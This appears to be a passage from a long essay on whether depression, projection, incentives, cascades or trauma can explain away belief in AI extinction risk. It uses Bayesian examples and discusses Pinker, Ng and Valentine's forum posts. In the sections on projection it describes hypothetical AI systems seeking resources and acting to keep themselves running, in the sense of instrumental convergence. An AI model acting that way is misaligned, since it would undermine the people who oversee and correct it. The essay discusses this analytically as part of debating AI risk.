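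In 1,000 situations like hers, the risk would be real in 100, and the expert would be alarmed in 60 of those. The expert would also be alarmed in 180 of the 900 where the risk is not real. That makes 240 alarms, 60 of them correct, so hearing one should raise her probability that the risk is real from 10% to 25%.

Then she learns that this expert's alarm depends only on his temperament, and that he had a 0.5 chance of being alarmed whether or not the risk was real. He would therefore be alarmed in 50 of the 100 situations with a real risk and in 450 of the 900 without one. Since 50 of those 500 alarms are correct, her probability that the risk is real returns to 10%.

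More realistically, she may not know which kind of expert she is listening to. Suppose half of experts respond to the evidence and half only to their temperament. The chances of alarm are then halfway between the figures for the two kinds of expert, and her probability comes to about 15%.

| What determines the expert's alarm | Chance of alarm if the risk is real | Chance of alarm if it is not | Her probability after hearing the alarm |
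|---|---|---|---|
| The evidence | 0.6 | 0.2 | 25% |
| Temperament alone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10% |
| Unknown: half of all experts are of each kind | 0.55 | 0.35 | about 15% |

The answer is lower than 17.5%, which is halfway between 10% and 25%, because experts driven by temperament are alarmed more often and so make up about two thirds of the alarmed experts.

Even a complete debunking removes only the 15 percentage points that the testimony added, and it doesn't show that AI is safe. If the listener drops to 1% on hearing that the expert is depressed, she has treated his temperament as anti-reliable, in Klement's sense, rather than just unreliable. Jong and Visala's *Evolutionary debunking arguments against theism, reconsidered* makes a similar distinction between "falsehood-tracking" and "off-track" processes. If the expert had a 0.2 chance of being alarmed when the risk was real and a 0.6 chance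 when it wasn't, his alarm would lower her estimate, to about 4%.

The result also depends heavily on the prior. The alarm that raises this listener's estimate from 10% to 25% would raise an estimate of 0.1% to only about 0.3%. A sceptic who starts that low has little need to debunk anyone's belief. But she does need a reason for starting at 0.1%, and it has to come from what she knows about AI, not from the expert's psychology.

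### Many experts with one cause

Agreement among experts can be very strong evidence. If the listener hears from several experts who each respond to the evidence and judge independently, the first alarm raises her estimate to 25%, the second to 50%, the third to 75% and the fourth to 90%. Independence is a strong assumption. It means that, given the truth about the risk, one expert's alarm doesn't make another's more likely.

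Experts who share a teacher, an employer or a group of friends are not independent in this sense. Vavova mentions a "guru effect", in which students take on the views of a charismatic supervisor. If nine experts are alarmed only because they trust a tenth, who studied the evidence, the ten opinions count as one and the listener should stay at 25%. If all ten are alarmed only because the people around them are, she should return to 10%. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks have all worked at Anthropic, so their opinions count for less than three independent ones, though probably for more than one.

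A shared cause can also be good evidence. Ten engineers may be alarmed because they have all read the same report of cracks in a dam. Their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report, but the report may be excellent.

The listener may also be unsure whether the experts share a cause. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that they judge independently and a 50% chance that a common mood determines their views. The mood is equally likely to make them all alarmed or all calm, whether or not the risk is real. Her probability that the risk is real is then about 14% if she hears three alarmed experts, but only just over 10% if she hears ten. Ten independent experts would very rarely all be alarmed, even if the risk were real, so their unanimity makes her suspect a common mood. AI experts are far from unanimous, as the disagreement between Hinton and LeCun shows, and this is some evidence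 against a mood shared by the entire field.

A critic can also point to shared causes other than mood. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, bgarfinkel noticed that people who study existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) tend to worry most about the risks that are hardest to analyse. Someone first hearing of such a risk might reasonably give it about a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe by default. If that figure is right, settling the question will bring relief about nine times in ten. If nobody can settle it, the estimate stays at 10%, so the risks that are hardest to analyse end up causing the most worry.

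This could help explain, without reference to its members' mental health, why a whole community ranks AI so high. It is a fairly good debunking argument about the ranking. But it gives no reason to lower today's estimate for AI below 10%, because the one-in-ten chance of bad news balances the nine-in-ten chance of good news.

### Doubting one's own forecast

Someone who knows that she is prone to depression and has a p(doom) of 20% might wonder whether to lower that estimate. Screening off helps her less than it helps someone listening to her because, although she has the argument in front of her, she has to judge it with the same mind whose reliability is in question. Her position is a little like that of the participant with the puppy.

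By Vavova's rule, she should revise her belief to the extent that she has good independent reason to think she is mistaken. A tendency to depression gives her such a reason only if she also knows that it distorts forecasts of this kind, and in which direction. Vavova points out that people can't always correct for an influence, because they may not know how it has affected them.

Depression may not bias people towards pessimism. Some psychologists think it does, but others think it mainly removes the excessive optimism of healthy people, a possibility that *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?* sets out. A review of 75 studies with 7,305 participants, cited in *Hope, optimism and delusion*, found that people with and without depression were both biased towards optimism, but that the bias was about half as large in those with depression. If the same held for forecasts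 about AI, a mildly depressed forecaster would have to become slightly more pessimistic to correct her bias.

Other findings support a discount. *Losing the rose tinted glasses* notes that severely depressed people often show negative biases about themselves and their future. In the experiment reported in *Biased belief priors versus biased belief updating*, participants who scored high on depression began with more negative beliefs about whether others would choose them as partners, and how often others actually chose them did not explain this. But these studies mostly concern people's views of themselves and their own prospects, so it would be hard to derive from them a percentage by which to reduce a forecast about superintelligence.

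She could learn more from her own record. Suppose she writes down her p(doom) every Friday for a year and finds that it averages 35% in her bad weeks and 15% in her good ones, with no news about AI to explain the difference. She then has independent evidence that her mood affects the figure, and a rough idea of how much. She could reasonably stop trusting the 35%. This still doesn't show that 15% is correct, because something else might be distorting her judgement in the good weeks.

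*No-one in my org puts money in their pension* (Tobes, 2024) describes this kind of self-doubt. By February 2023, Tobes, who was working out how to respond to the risks of advanced AI, had a vague sense of impending doom most mornings. The possible causes included the difficulty of alignment and OpenAI's rapid progress, but also the winter darkness, uncertain funding and a "general tendency towards anxious thoughts and feelings".

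In a reply to a critic under the post, Tobes went further, partly worrying that the whole thing was "a form of group mental illness", in which people who were obsessed with abstract prediction, and whose sad childhood memories made them distrust the powerful, kept reinforcing one another's fears. But Tobes also partly felt that the ideas made sense. The calmer and more grounded Tobes felt, the healthier it seemed to acknowledge AI risk.

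The remark about calm is relevant evidence, even if it is what a member of such a group would say, because if anxiety were producing the belief, the belief should weaken when the anxiety does. The evidence is weak, since it relies on one person's impression of their own moods. It also does little to rule out the influence of the group, which is still there on calm days. The feeling that the ideas make sense is hardly any evidence, because the participant with the puppy felt the same about the data on pets.

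The post also describes a doctoral student in machine learning who told Tobes in the spring of 2021 that he felt lonely and a bit crazy because no one in his lab took AI risk seriously, and that he thought AI was actually going to kill him. Tobes wondered whether loneliness during lockdown had more to do with the student's anxiety than AI did. A year later the student had left his doctorate and felt much better, but he still thought AI was likely to kill him. Loneliness evidently wasn't keeping the belief going, though it might have started it, since people often keep a belief after its original cause has gone.

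Doubts like these may never become strong enough to justify giving up a belief. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls such situations "gray cases" and argues that learning about an irrelevant influence can still give the person a practical reason to do something about the worry. An obvious step is to go through the arguments again with someone else. In March 2023 Tobes and a friend wrote out and discussed what they thought about the risk. No new technology had ever killed humanity, and there was little hard evidence that AI was dangerous. But intelligence is the main tool for gaining power, and more powerful groups of people have often suddenly ruined smaller ones. When the friend asked for a number, Tobes said "maybe like 20%?" The friend had been reading about AI too and was just as confused, so a calmer friend who had read none of it might have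 been a better check.

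## Anxiety, depression, projection and bias as explanations

A debunking argument against belief in AI risk needs to identify a process that could have produced the belief whether or not AI is dangerous. Critics have proposed low mood or anxiety, a habit of projecting human drives onto machines, the rewards of raising the alarm, and repetition. Each explanation leads to predictions that evidence can support or undermine. Some critics also make arguments about AI itself, which need a separate answer.

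### Anxiety and depression

In the simplest version of this explanation, someone feels dread for no obvious reason and accounts for it with a frightening but respectable story about the future. In an online discussion of fear about AI, one commenter described two acquaintances whose environmental fears seemed to work this way. The commenter thought they really had anxiety, panic attacks or something similar, and that environmentalism served as "camouflage". They wondered why they felt so bad when their lives were going fairly well, and concluded that it was because humanity was about to destroy the world. This belief kept them from seeing a doctor or talking to a friend, and the news could always make them feel worse. The commenter had not seen this happen with AI, and accepted that the environment is also a real problem.

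*Paranoia, Cognitive Biases, and Catastrophic Thought Patterns*, an essay posted online, argues that for some people, fear of AI has less to do with external threats than with "an inability to escape obsessive catastrophic thoughts". It mentions generalized anxiety disorder and obsessive-compulsive disorder, which can lead people to fixate on worst cases. In extreme cases, they may read AI news compulsively or hoard supplies, which feeds the fear.

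Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* attributes the anxiety to a whole culture. Because warnings about AI resemble older prophecies of destruction and redemption, Thelot considers them less important for policy than as "an expression of repressed ancient anxieties". The resemblance is a reason for some suspicion, since the older prophecies failed. But it doesn't show whether the alignment problem is solvable, and the older prophets had no comparable argument about how a machine would behave.

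A strong emotion might also distort someone's response to a danger without causing their belief in it. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, argues that when a risk arouses strong feelings, people focus on how bad the outcome would be and neglect how likely it is. Their concern then barely changes even when the probability changes a great deal. He cites experiments involving electric shocks and arsenic as evidence. Extinction is about as bad as outcomes get, so a person might be just as frightened by a 0.1% chance of it as by a 10% chance. This would explain the strength of the fear better than it explains the belief, since someone could be terrified while holding a very low p(doom).

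If mood produces belief in AI risk, believers should tend to worry about many other things too, and the belief should appear after the low mood and fade with it. The belief didn't fade for the doctoral student Tobes described, though one case proves little. The explanation also has to account for why these people worry about AI in particular, since many anxious people never think about superintelligence. A critic can reply that people fix on whatever danger their friends talk about, but that attributes much of the belief to friends' influence rather than to mood.

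Surveys can test part of this explanation. *P(doom) versus AI optimism* found that Americans' attitudes to AI vary with neuroticism and loneliness, but this correlation doesn't show whether the mood or the belief came first.

Several prominent critics of the warnings think that the belief comes before the distress. According to The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*, LeCun wrote while he was at Meta that pessimists "just get depressed and give up, awaiting their fate". He added that fear alone is no reason to dismiss a risk. Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, accuses the companies of "doom trolling", which he thinks damages the mental health of tens of millions of people. Émile Torres, a philosopher who has written a history of ideas about human extinction, describes an "existential mood" that arises from people's assumptions about whether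 extinction is possible, how likely it is and how soon it could come. Around 2017, a political scientist told Torres that every day felt like a funeral, according to Torres's *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* (2026).

These critics have a good case against frightening people needlessly, but their claim that prophecies of doom make people depressed weakens the mood explanation. If they are right, believers' depression can't be used as evidence that depression produced the belief. Both could happen in the same person, with fear leading to more reading and the reading to more fear.

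### Projection

Projection means attributing one's own feelings or drives to someone or something else. Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, wrote that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He found it telling that many "techno-prophets" never consider that AI might develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate civilization.

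This is a psychological explanation of the belief, but it accompanies an argument on the merits. Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, gave a fuller version in 2019, and the steps are roughly these:

1. Intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal. The goal itself is something separate.
2. Human beings want to dominate rivals and amass resources because natural selection, a competitive process, gave them those goals along with their intelligence.
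3. AI comes from engineers, not from natural selection.
4. So an AI could be extremely intelligent and have no wish to dominate anyone.

Pinker argued that "being smart is not the same as wanting something." His argument doesn't mention the people who worry about AI, and it would be just as good if they were all women. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* supports it with the example of elephants, which are among the most intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear dominance hierarchy, and people might not link intelligence with dominance if they had evolved from such an animal.

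The usual reply accepts the first step and relies on it. If goals are separate from intelligence, a very intelligent system could have a goal that its makers never intended. According to the third of the five premises set out earlier, resources and survival would help with almost any such goal, so the system might take resources for the same reason that a builder orders bricks. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. Similarly, a herd of elephants with no interest in dominating a farmer may still eat his crops. A commenter on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* was "surprised and saddened" that Pinker had debated the subject for years without showing familiarity with instrumental convergence.

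Pinker had at least addressed the worry. In 2015 he considered an AI so good at one of its goals, "like commandeering energy", that it disregarded human safety. He answered that this assumes AI will arrive faster than people can design precautions, whereas progress was "hype-defyingly slow". That answer is much less convincing now that progress has sped up. In 2019 Pinker called such scenarios "self-refuting". He argued that they require people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the world untested, and an AI that can rewire brains but can't work out what its makers meant.

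His complaint about the AI's stupidity conflicts with his own first step, that being smart is not the same as wanting something. If that is true, a machine could understand exactly what its makers meant and have no motive to do it. His point about testing is stronger. Engineers do test what they build. The question is whether their tests would reveal a dangerous system before it was too late, and the psychology of people who worry about AI doesn't help answer it.

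If projection explained belief in AI risk, the case for the risk should depend on the assumption that machines crave power, and it should fail without that assumption. Many films do depend on it, but the third premise doesn't mention any craving. We might also expect domineering people to fear AI more than meek people do. A survey could check this, but Pinker cites no such evidence in either essay.

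The Los Angeles Times' *The real reason we're afraid of robots* (2020) proposes a different projection, in which people mistake their own fear of machines for hostility in the machines. On this account, people intuitively think of minds as immaterial, so a thinking machine disturbs them as a golem would, the clay figure that comes to life in Jewish legend. This might explain why a lifelike robot unsettles people who have never thought about its goals. It is less convincing as an explanation for Coxon, who spent three years helping to build thinking machines.

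Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), goes further than Pinker. He calls malevolent superintelligence a "fantasy", the dark counterpart of the hope that AI will surpass people and transform the world for the better. Pinker thinks people wrongly attribute male goals to AI, while Seymour denies that a large language model has any goals of its own, "any more than a thermostat" does. In his view, a model's "goal" only describes its regular output and can't cause anything. He argues that the case for AI risk shifts from this descriptive sense of the word to another, in which goals are causes that generate further goals, such as self-preservation.

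Seymour sets out the argument about resources in some detail before rejecting it, and he doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere. He is right that a step is missing between "engineers trained this system to predict text" and "this system will try to survive". But the danger doesn't depend on whether the system has an inner life. A chess program presumably has none, yet it protects its queen because losing it tends to lose the game. If an AI agent regularly chose actions that kept it running, it would make little difference to anyone in its way whether it had a goal of surviving or just behaved that way. Whether future systems will behave like this is an empirical question. Calling the prospect a fantasy doesn't help answer it, and Seymour's argument about goals doesn't need the word.

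Pinker has also explained the belief by the habits of a group. In a 2023 dialogue quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, he attributed to people who discuss the threat a "bad epistemic habit" of adding one dubious assumption to another until they have left experience far behind. He called this an occupational hazard of communities that pride themselves on "raw brainpower". Insult aside, he is right that long chains of premises are fragile, as with the five premises that come to 8% at 60% each. But this lowers a person's p(doom) only if they had not already multiplied the probabilities. Pinker was still arguing about the risk, by then with Alexander, when his *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) appeared in November.

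### Reward and consistency

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the research team Google Brain, prefers to explain alarm by what people get out of it. He did so in a letter, The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, which opened the Halloween issue of his newsletter, The Batch (2024), on October 30. He lists several incentives:

- AI companies can use fear to persuade governments to burden their competitors with regulation, including those who release their models openly.
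- Entrepreneurs can excite investors, because a technology that could destroy the world "has to be worth a lot".
- Alarm is a cheap way to get attention.
- A company or a legislator can pose as the saviour who will protect everybody from the danger.
- New rules create customers for firms that help others comply with them.

Someone could respond to any of these incentives without believing the warning. Ng then describes a process that could produce sincere belief. He has seen people make mild statements about the dangers of AI, receive some attention or praise, and become more alarmist over time. After a few steps, "commitment and consistency bias" can make them feel obliged to stay in line with what they have already said.

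If rewards explain the alarm, it should be strongest among people who profit from it and rare among people who lose money because of it. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues instead that experts with no ties to the big companies are just as concerned as those who work there. Some of the loudest warnings come from people who gave up money, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in the technology industry, Amodei was discussing the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity.

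This is good evidence against the idea that Amodei invented the danger to sell Claude. (Alexander's examples are not all equally strong. He says Hinton had no affiliation with a major AI company, a few lines after noting that Hinton quit Google in 2023.) But the evidence doesn't refute everything in Ng's letter. Someone who gives up $2 million may still enjoy the attention, and someone who has given the same warning since 2013 has 13 years of statements to stay consistent with. But consistency bias can't explain why Amodei gave the warning in the first place.

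The same bias would affect sceptics. Pinker has been publicly unworried since at least 2015, and LeCun, who according to Alexander runs a $3 billion AI company, has a reputation and a business to protect. Some people do change their minds in public, as Schmidt did.

The commercial explanation became popular again after Coxon resigned. Seymour borrowed the term "criti-hype" from the scholar Lee Vinsel, who coined it for criticism that both feeds hype and feeds on it. A few weeks later, *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) described how extinction warnings can double as advertising. A warning can help sales and also be true, as when a locksmith tells customers about real burglaries.

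Ng lists these motives but declines to use them against anyone in particular. He writes that a specific person's motivations "are hard to guess", so when he debates a policy he usually keeps to its likely effects. He says understanding people's motives helps him empathise with them and predict what they will do. He also declares his own motives, which are strong support for the AI community and for open-source software. But he thinks "arguments based on substantive issues ultimately carry the most weight".

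Ng had also asked believers for their reasons before he wrote about their psychology. In his 2023 Halloween letter in The Batch, he reported seeking out people who worried about extinction to learn how they thought it could happen. They mentioned a criminal or terrorist using AI to make a bioweapon, and an AI inadvertently wiping out humanity. Asking for reasons first is consistent with the milder version of Lewis's rule. The 2024 letter is weaker in this respect, because Ng calls the dangers "science fiction" without giving a reason. The newsletter's website also introduces that letter with the question of why well-informed people worry about "unrealistic dangers", which assumes that they are mistaken.

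### Availability cascades

People often judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, used it as the basis for their theory of cascades, in which repetition makes a belief easier to recall and so more plausible. The process usually starts with a striking event.

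In what Kuran and Sunstein call an informational cascade, people who know little about a subject may adopt a belief because others seem to hold it. They stress that there is "nothing irrational" about joining one, since other people may well know more. In a reputational cascade, people endorse the belief to win approval or avoid trouble, whatever they privately think. Activists, companies and officials who understand this can try to start a cascade on purpose. Ball makes this kind of claim in complaining that the AI industry "groomed" the public.

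The theory fits the Coxon episode in one respect, because it predicts that luck and timing will matter more than content, and the content was old. But Lichtenberg also suggests that the public was receptive for other reasons. A Reuters/Ipsos survey had found that 77% of respondents worried about electricity rates rising because of data centres. That worry would make people more willing to listen to complaints about AI companies, though it has nothing to do with extinction.

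A cascade in September 2026 can explain why many newcomers took up the belief, but not why Coxon or Hubinger already held it. Kuran and Sunstein note that a cascade may not sway people who have considerable information of their own. They also describe local cascades, confined to a place or a core of activists, and a critic could argue that one of these had occurred in the AI labs years earlier. The critic would need evidence that researchers there copied one another more than they examined the problem.

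A small model with invented numbers shows how a cascade can spread a true belief. Suppose a warning is equally likely to be right or wrong, and anyone who investigates it privately reaches the correct verdict 70% of the time. People announce their verdicts one at a time, and each person hears all the earlier ones. If the first two agree that the warning is right, the third should agree too, even if her own research points the other way, because two verdicts outweigh one. Everyone after her should do the same. If the first two disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the process starts again with the next pair.

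The first pair to agree therefore decides what everyone else says. There is a 49% chance that both people in a pair are right (0.7 × 0.7) and a 9% chance that both are wrong (0.3 × 0.3), so the crowd ends up right in 49 of every 58 cases, or about 84% of the time, and wrong in the other 16%. A thousand people who agree in this way provide no more evidence than the two who started it, whereas a large majority of a thousand people who had judged separately would almost certainly be right.

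In this model, cascades spread true beliefs more often than false ones, but only because the people who start them judge the question better than chance. Reputational pressure would undermine this result, because people who only say what others expect of them add no information.

Some campaigns have spread beliefs that were plainly true. Kuran and Sunstein include the campaign against smoking among their examples of cascades and write that such campaigns "often produce social benefits" by drawing attention to neglected problems. Andreessen gives a different impression in *Availability Cascades*, where he calls the theory the most important idea he has encountered in 20 years and introduces it with H. L. Mencken's remark that politicians frighten people with hobgoblins, "most of them imaginary". The theory includes no estimate of what proportion of such fears are unfounded.

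A cascade can also suppress a warning. Lichtenberg observes that for years politicians mostly could not safely say that AI could cause extinction. If researchers or senators kept quiet because everyone around them seemed to find the idea ridiculous, that was a reputational cascade too, and the apparent agreement that AI was safe was weak evidence of its safety. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2009) point out in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* that the availability heuristic can work in either direction. People take excessive precautions against dangers they can easily call to mind and do too little about those they can't. They could underestimate the chance of human extinction because nobody remembers one, or overestimate the danger from AI because many people remember *The Terminator*.

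## The claim that AI doom is trauma and addiction

Michael Smith, who writes as Valentine, gives the most developed psychological account of the fear of AI, which he used to feel himself. He joined the rationalists in 2011 and mostly left in late 2018. In 2012 he co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which taught clear thinking at workshops. He writes on LessWrong, a rationalist forum where belief in AI risk is common, that in 2020 he realised he had been using fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug".

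In late 2022 he published "Here's the exit" on the forum, for readers who wanted to stop being afraid. His own fear was worst in 2015 and 2016, and he says he more or less had to break down before he could escape it.

### How the addiction works

Valentine thinks of addiction as a way of bearing an intolerable feeling without dealing with its cause. An alcoholic who feels inadequate drinks to numb the feeling. It comes back, because drinking does nothing about the inadequacy, and so the alcoholic drinks again. In the post and in his replies to readers, Valentine describes fear of AI in much the same way:

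1. A person has an old pain that has nothing to do with AI and feels intolerable.
2. Their mind learns to avoid the pain by thinking hard about something frightening in the outside world, such as AI.
3. Some of the pain still gets through, but now it seems to be about AI. The person takes it as a measure of the danger and thinks about AI even more.
4. All this thinking keeps the body in a state of alarm and leaves the pain where it was, so the person needs more distraction and the habit gets stronger.

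In a hypothetical case, Ruth has felt dread in the evenings since childhood. One night she reads a forecast about superintelligence, and for two hours her dread is about something specific. She feels alert and even important. The next evening the dread is back, and she looks for another forecast.

Valentine uses "sobriety" to mean facing the pain until the urge to escape it fades. He advises readers who start thinking about AI to pause, take a breath, notice their feet and the screen in front of them, and then carry on with what they were doing. He warns that the pain will feel worse at first, as in drug withdrawal.

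He offers his own history as evidence, along with an argument about news of a mass shooting. Some people hear the news and are sad, while others fall apart. Since they all heard about the same event, he concludes that the difference lies in what it stirs up in each of them. This is reasonable, but it explains why reactions differ and doesn't show which reaction fits the event. If two people hear a fire alarm and only one runs, the difference between them doesn't show whether there is a fire.

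He also gives a rule for recognising the problem. If someone's body is preparing to fight or flee, but their survival doesn't depend on what they do within minutes, they are not perceiving reality accurately. One reader replied with the case of a prisoner who will die of thirst in a few days, locked in a room whose door has a five-digit combination lock. Trying all 100,000 combinations takes about 28 hours at one second each. No single minute matters, but the prisoner is in mortal danger and needs to get started. Another reader defended the rule on the ground that a pounding heart doesn't help anyone work through combinations. That is probably true, but it supports the rule only as advice about panic, since a prisoner who panics has still perceived the danger correctly.

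Valentine says repeatedly that he isn't denying AI risk and that the arguments for it might be perfectly correct. But he also tells frightened readers that AI looks like such a threat because they are projecting their "inner hell" onto the world, and that they almost certainly can't see the real problem clearly. These claims go beyond distress to what causes the belief and whether believers can judge it. When he imagines a reader asking what to do about the real AI problem, he answers that the need to ask comes from the addiction. If a reader accepts this, any objection they raise also counts as a symptom.

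### What readers of the post said

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, agreed with much of the post. He thought that people who act out of deep fear often defeat their own purposes, and that many rationalists live in a state of emergency that is bad for long-term decisions. Paying attention to his body had even helped him with his annoyance at the post. But he rejected the post's all-or-nothing choice between staying drunk and getting sober. He wrote that people can do good work while they gradually come to terms with their emotions, and that almost all the important work in history was probably done that way.

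Valentine replied that he wasn't asking anyone to heal every trauma first, but he maintained that there is "basically no point" in working on AI risk for someone who has this particular trauma and hasn't dealt with it. Ngo disagreed with that too, and his position is easier to defend. An engineer with an untreated fear of flying can still find a fault in an aircraft, and her colleagues can check whether she is right.

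A reader called gjm found it very plausible that old pain drives at least some of the terror about AI, and would have found the post very valuable if it had said this was true of some people and explained how to tell whether you are one of them. But gjm objected to the claim that anyone terrified of an apocalypse must be living in an illusion. Other critics complained similarly that Valentine had found a mistake in himself and assumed everybody else was making it.

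Several readers reported that they weren't frightened at all:

- One wrote that the description didn't fit "even a little", and that AI was nevertheless likely to wipe out humanity.
- Another agreed, and would much rather have thought about building new things than about preventing disaster.
- A third had worried about *not* being afraid, since a person who really believed in the danger ought to feel something. This reader tried visualising the catastrophe and felt a calm sadness.

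These reports don't refute Valentine's account of fear, because it concerns people who are afraid. But they are a problem for anyone who uses the account to explain belief in AI risk generally, since these readers have the belief without the feeling that is supposed to produce it. A defender could say that their calm is itself a way of avoiding pain. The account would then cover everybody, but it would predict nothing about how believers feel.

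Other readers found the post close to the truth. One said it described how they used to operate and would have been "tremendously good advice" at the time, though they still thought AI might kill everyone. *Sam's Shortform*, a separate series of notes on the forum, describes a similar change. Sam became steadily more anxious about extinction over about a year from March 2023. After a lot of "processing", Sam is no longer anxious about the end of the world, only about things like talking to people and preparing presentations.

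If fear alone sustained the belief, these people should have stopped believing when their fear went away. However, they are a biased sample. Someone who calmed down and stopped believing would have little reason to keep posting about AI risk on LessWrong, so the posts there come mostly from people who still believe.

One reader posted a poll in the comments asking whether Valentine's description resonated with people's experience. Readers voted by clicking "agree" under an answer. Such a poll is weak evidence of how common the problem is, because readers chose whether to vote. Suppose that 10,000 people read the post and it fits 500 of them. If half of those 500 vote "yes" because they feel recognised, and 2% of the others vote "no", "yes" will win by 250 votes to 190. That is 57% of the vote, although the description fits only 5% of readers.

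The bias could also run the other way. One person wrote that reading the post made them feel awful and helpless, and that they deliberately stopped reading. Either way, the question was about experience, so a "yes" doesn't show whether someone who had been through all this still expected catastrophe or had changed their mind.

### Early trauma and the spread of alarm

Valentine returned to the subject in June 2025 with *Consider chilling out in 2028*, which is more careful, and one reader thanked him for taking the earlier criticism to heart. He begins with his parents, who had lived through predictions of unbreathable air, overpopulation and computer collapse at the millennium, and who greeted each new one with "Yep. This again." His father thought that people who can't face their own death turn plausible concerns into threats to everyone's existence. Valentine isn't sure that death explains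 all of it, and proposes an earlier cause.

Suppose, he says, that many very smart people suffered a trauma before they could speak, such as not being held as infants. They have no memory of it that they could put into words, so the pain affects how they see the whole world. An infant cries to get help, and the adult version of crying is persuading others that the world is horrifying. When a group of such people agree that everything is terrible, each feels briefly heard, but nobody has been comforted, so they have to cry louder.

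Valentine compares the result to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise in pitch forever but actually repeats. He suspects that talk about the danger of AI likewise always seems to be getting more urgent. The theory allows for the danger being real, because a real problem is a particularly good thing to cry about.

One commenter found it implausible that a wide range of accomplished researchers had a childhood trauma that spoiled their judgement about AI but not about work where others could check their success. Another claimed to be grimmer and more traumatised than most people on the forum, yet expected advanced AI to arrive much later than most of them did. Valentine considered this only slight evidence against his claim, since most traumas don't turn people into alcoholics either.

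That is a fair answer about one person, but it makes the theory hard to test. Trauma need not lead to fear of AI, and a frightened person who recalls no trauma may have suffered it too early to remember, so it is hard to think of a life story that would count against the theory. Valentine partly admits this, saying that people who are quite sure of their reasoning could sensibly ignore the idea as "a hard-to-falsify distraction".

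He is not very committed to the infant example. His broader claim is that frightening predictions spread because they are frightening, whether or not they are true, and that trauma is one mechanism that could cause this. Readers suggested others. Nate Showell thought that expecting the end of the world gives people a good excuse to neglect bills and dirty dishes. Another reader thought that sharing a belief in short deadlines gives people company, like huddling around a fire at night.

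The broader claim has better support than the theory about infants. Oliver Habryka, one of the readers who replied, accepted that publicity was biased towards forecasts in which powerful AI arrives very soon. He thought this was partly justified, because those scenarios call for action now. But people don't work out how much attention a forecast deserves before passing it on, so frightening forecasts probably don't get the right amount. This is a reason to be wary of the forecasts that happen to reach us, but not of one that someone has carefully checked.

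### Whether it is Bulverism

One commenter complained that the trauma theory was too much like Bulverism, which means explaining why people are wrong before showing that they are. Valentine denied this because he wanted both sides to agree on signs that would show whether he was right, and then to check them. A third person wrote the argument out in steps and thought it went further than ordinary Bulverism, because trauma was supposed to both make the group wrong and keep it from noticing. The same person pointed out that people outside LessWrong also predict a risk from AI, and that the psychology of the forum's members can hardly make those people wrong.

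Valentine answers part of the charge in his clarifications. When a critic took him to be saying that AI risk is a non-issue and all psychological projection, he put the chance of that at "nonzero, but close to zero". His best guess was that the degree of doom is "exaggerated but not fabricated". So he doesn't assume that belief in AI risk is false, and anyone who cites him as having explained it away is misreading him.

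The word "exaggerated" is more of a problem. To know that a fear is exaggerated, someone has to know roughly how large the danger is, and Valentine doesn't try to estimate it. He says his suspicion comes from having seen some very basic beliefs turn out to be projection, not from going through the arguments and refuting them. So on the size of the risk, he does explain an error before showing that there is one, though he offers the explanation as a hypothesis. He meant his test to provide the missing evidence.

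### The 2028 test

Valentine proposed that if January 2028 arrives and the situation "feels basically like it does today", people should pause and seriously reconsider their focus on doom. He called this a collective stop-loss order, after an investor's advance instruction to sell a share if it falls to a certain price. Such an order lets people decide while they are calm. He chose the date because *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, would by then have largely come true or failed. He expected believers to say in 2028 that AI was taking a little longer than they had thought but was still just around the corner.

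Habryka replied that most people he knew with fairly short forecasts thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period. He roughly estimated that the test made no sense for about 80% of the predictions people had registered. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, said that he had believed the timeline was that short at the time, but that his own estimate had since moved to a 50% chance by the end of 2028.

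The 80% figure allows a rough estimate of how little an uneventful 2028 would support the claim that distress drives the forecasts. Suppose an observer thinks distress and evidence are equally likely to drive them. She assumes that 2028 is certain to be uneventful if distress does, and 80% likely to be if evidence does. If nothing happens, her probability for distress should rise from 50% to about 56%.

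Even that small increase is too large, because it leaves out ordinary mistakes. Forecasters can misjudge the supply of chips or the difficulty of a research problem for reasons unrelated to their childhoods. People who thought in 2013 that self-driving cars were imminent were mostly wrong because of mistakes like these. A record of delays also doesn't show that something will never happen. In June 2022, after the developers of the cryptocurrency Ethereum had postponed a major technical change for years, one reader's brother bet that it was at least two more years away, but it happened that September.

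The possible results in 2028 look like this:

| What people see in January 2028 | If distress drives the alarm | If evidence drives the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| AI has barely advanced and believers are as alarmed as ever | Expected | Possible, since many of them forecast the 2030s |
| AI has advanced a great deal and there has been no catastrophe | Possible, since real advances give distress something to fasten on | Expected by most believers |
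| There has been a catastrophe | Possible, since distressed people can be right | Possible |

None of these results would distinguish a psychological fear from a forecast that was wrong for ordinary reasons. A quiet 2028 would be even weaker evidence about whether superintelligence is dangerous. As one commenter observed, it would suggest that superintelligence is further off, but not how it will behave when it arrives. Waiting to see whether superintelligence kills anyone would settle the matter, but the commenter compared this to pulling a trigger to find out whether a gun is loaded.

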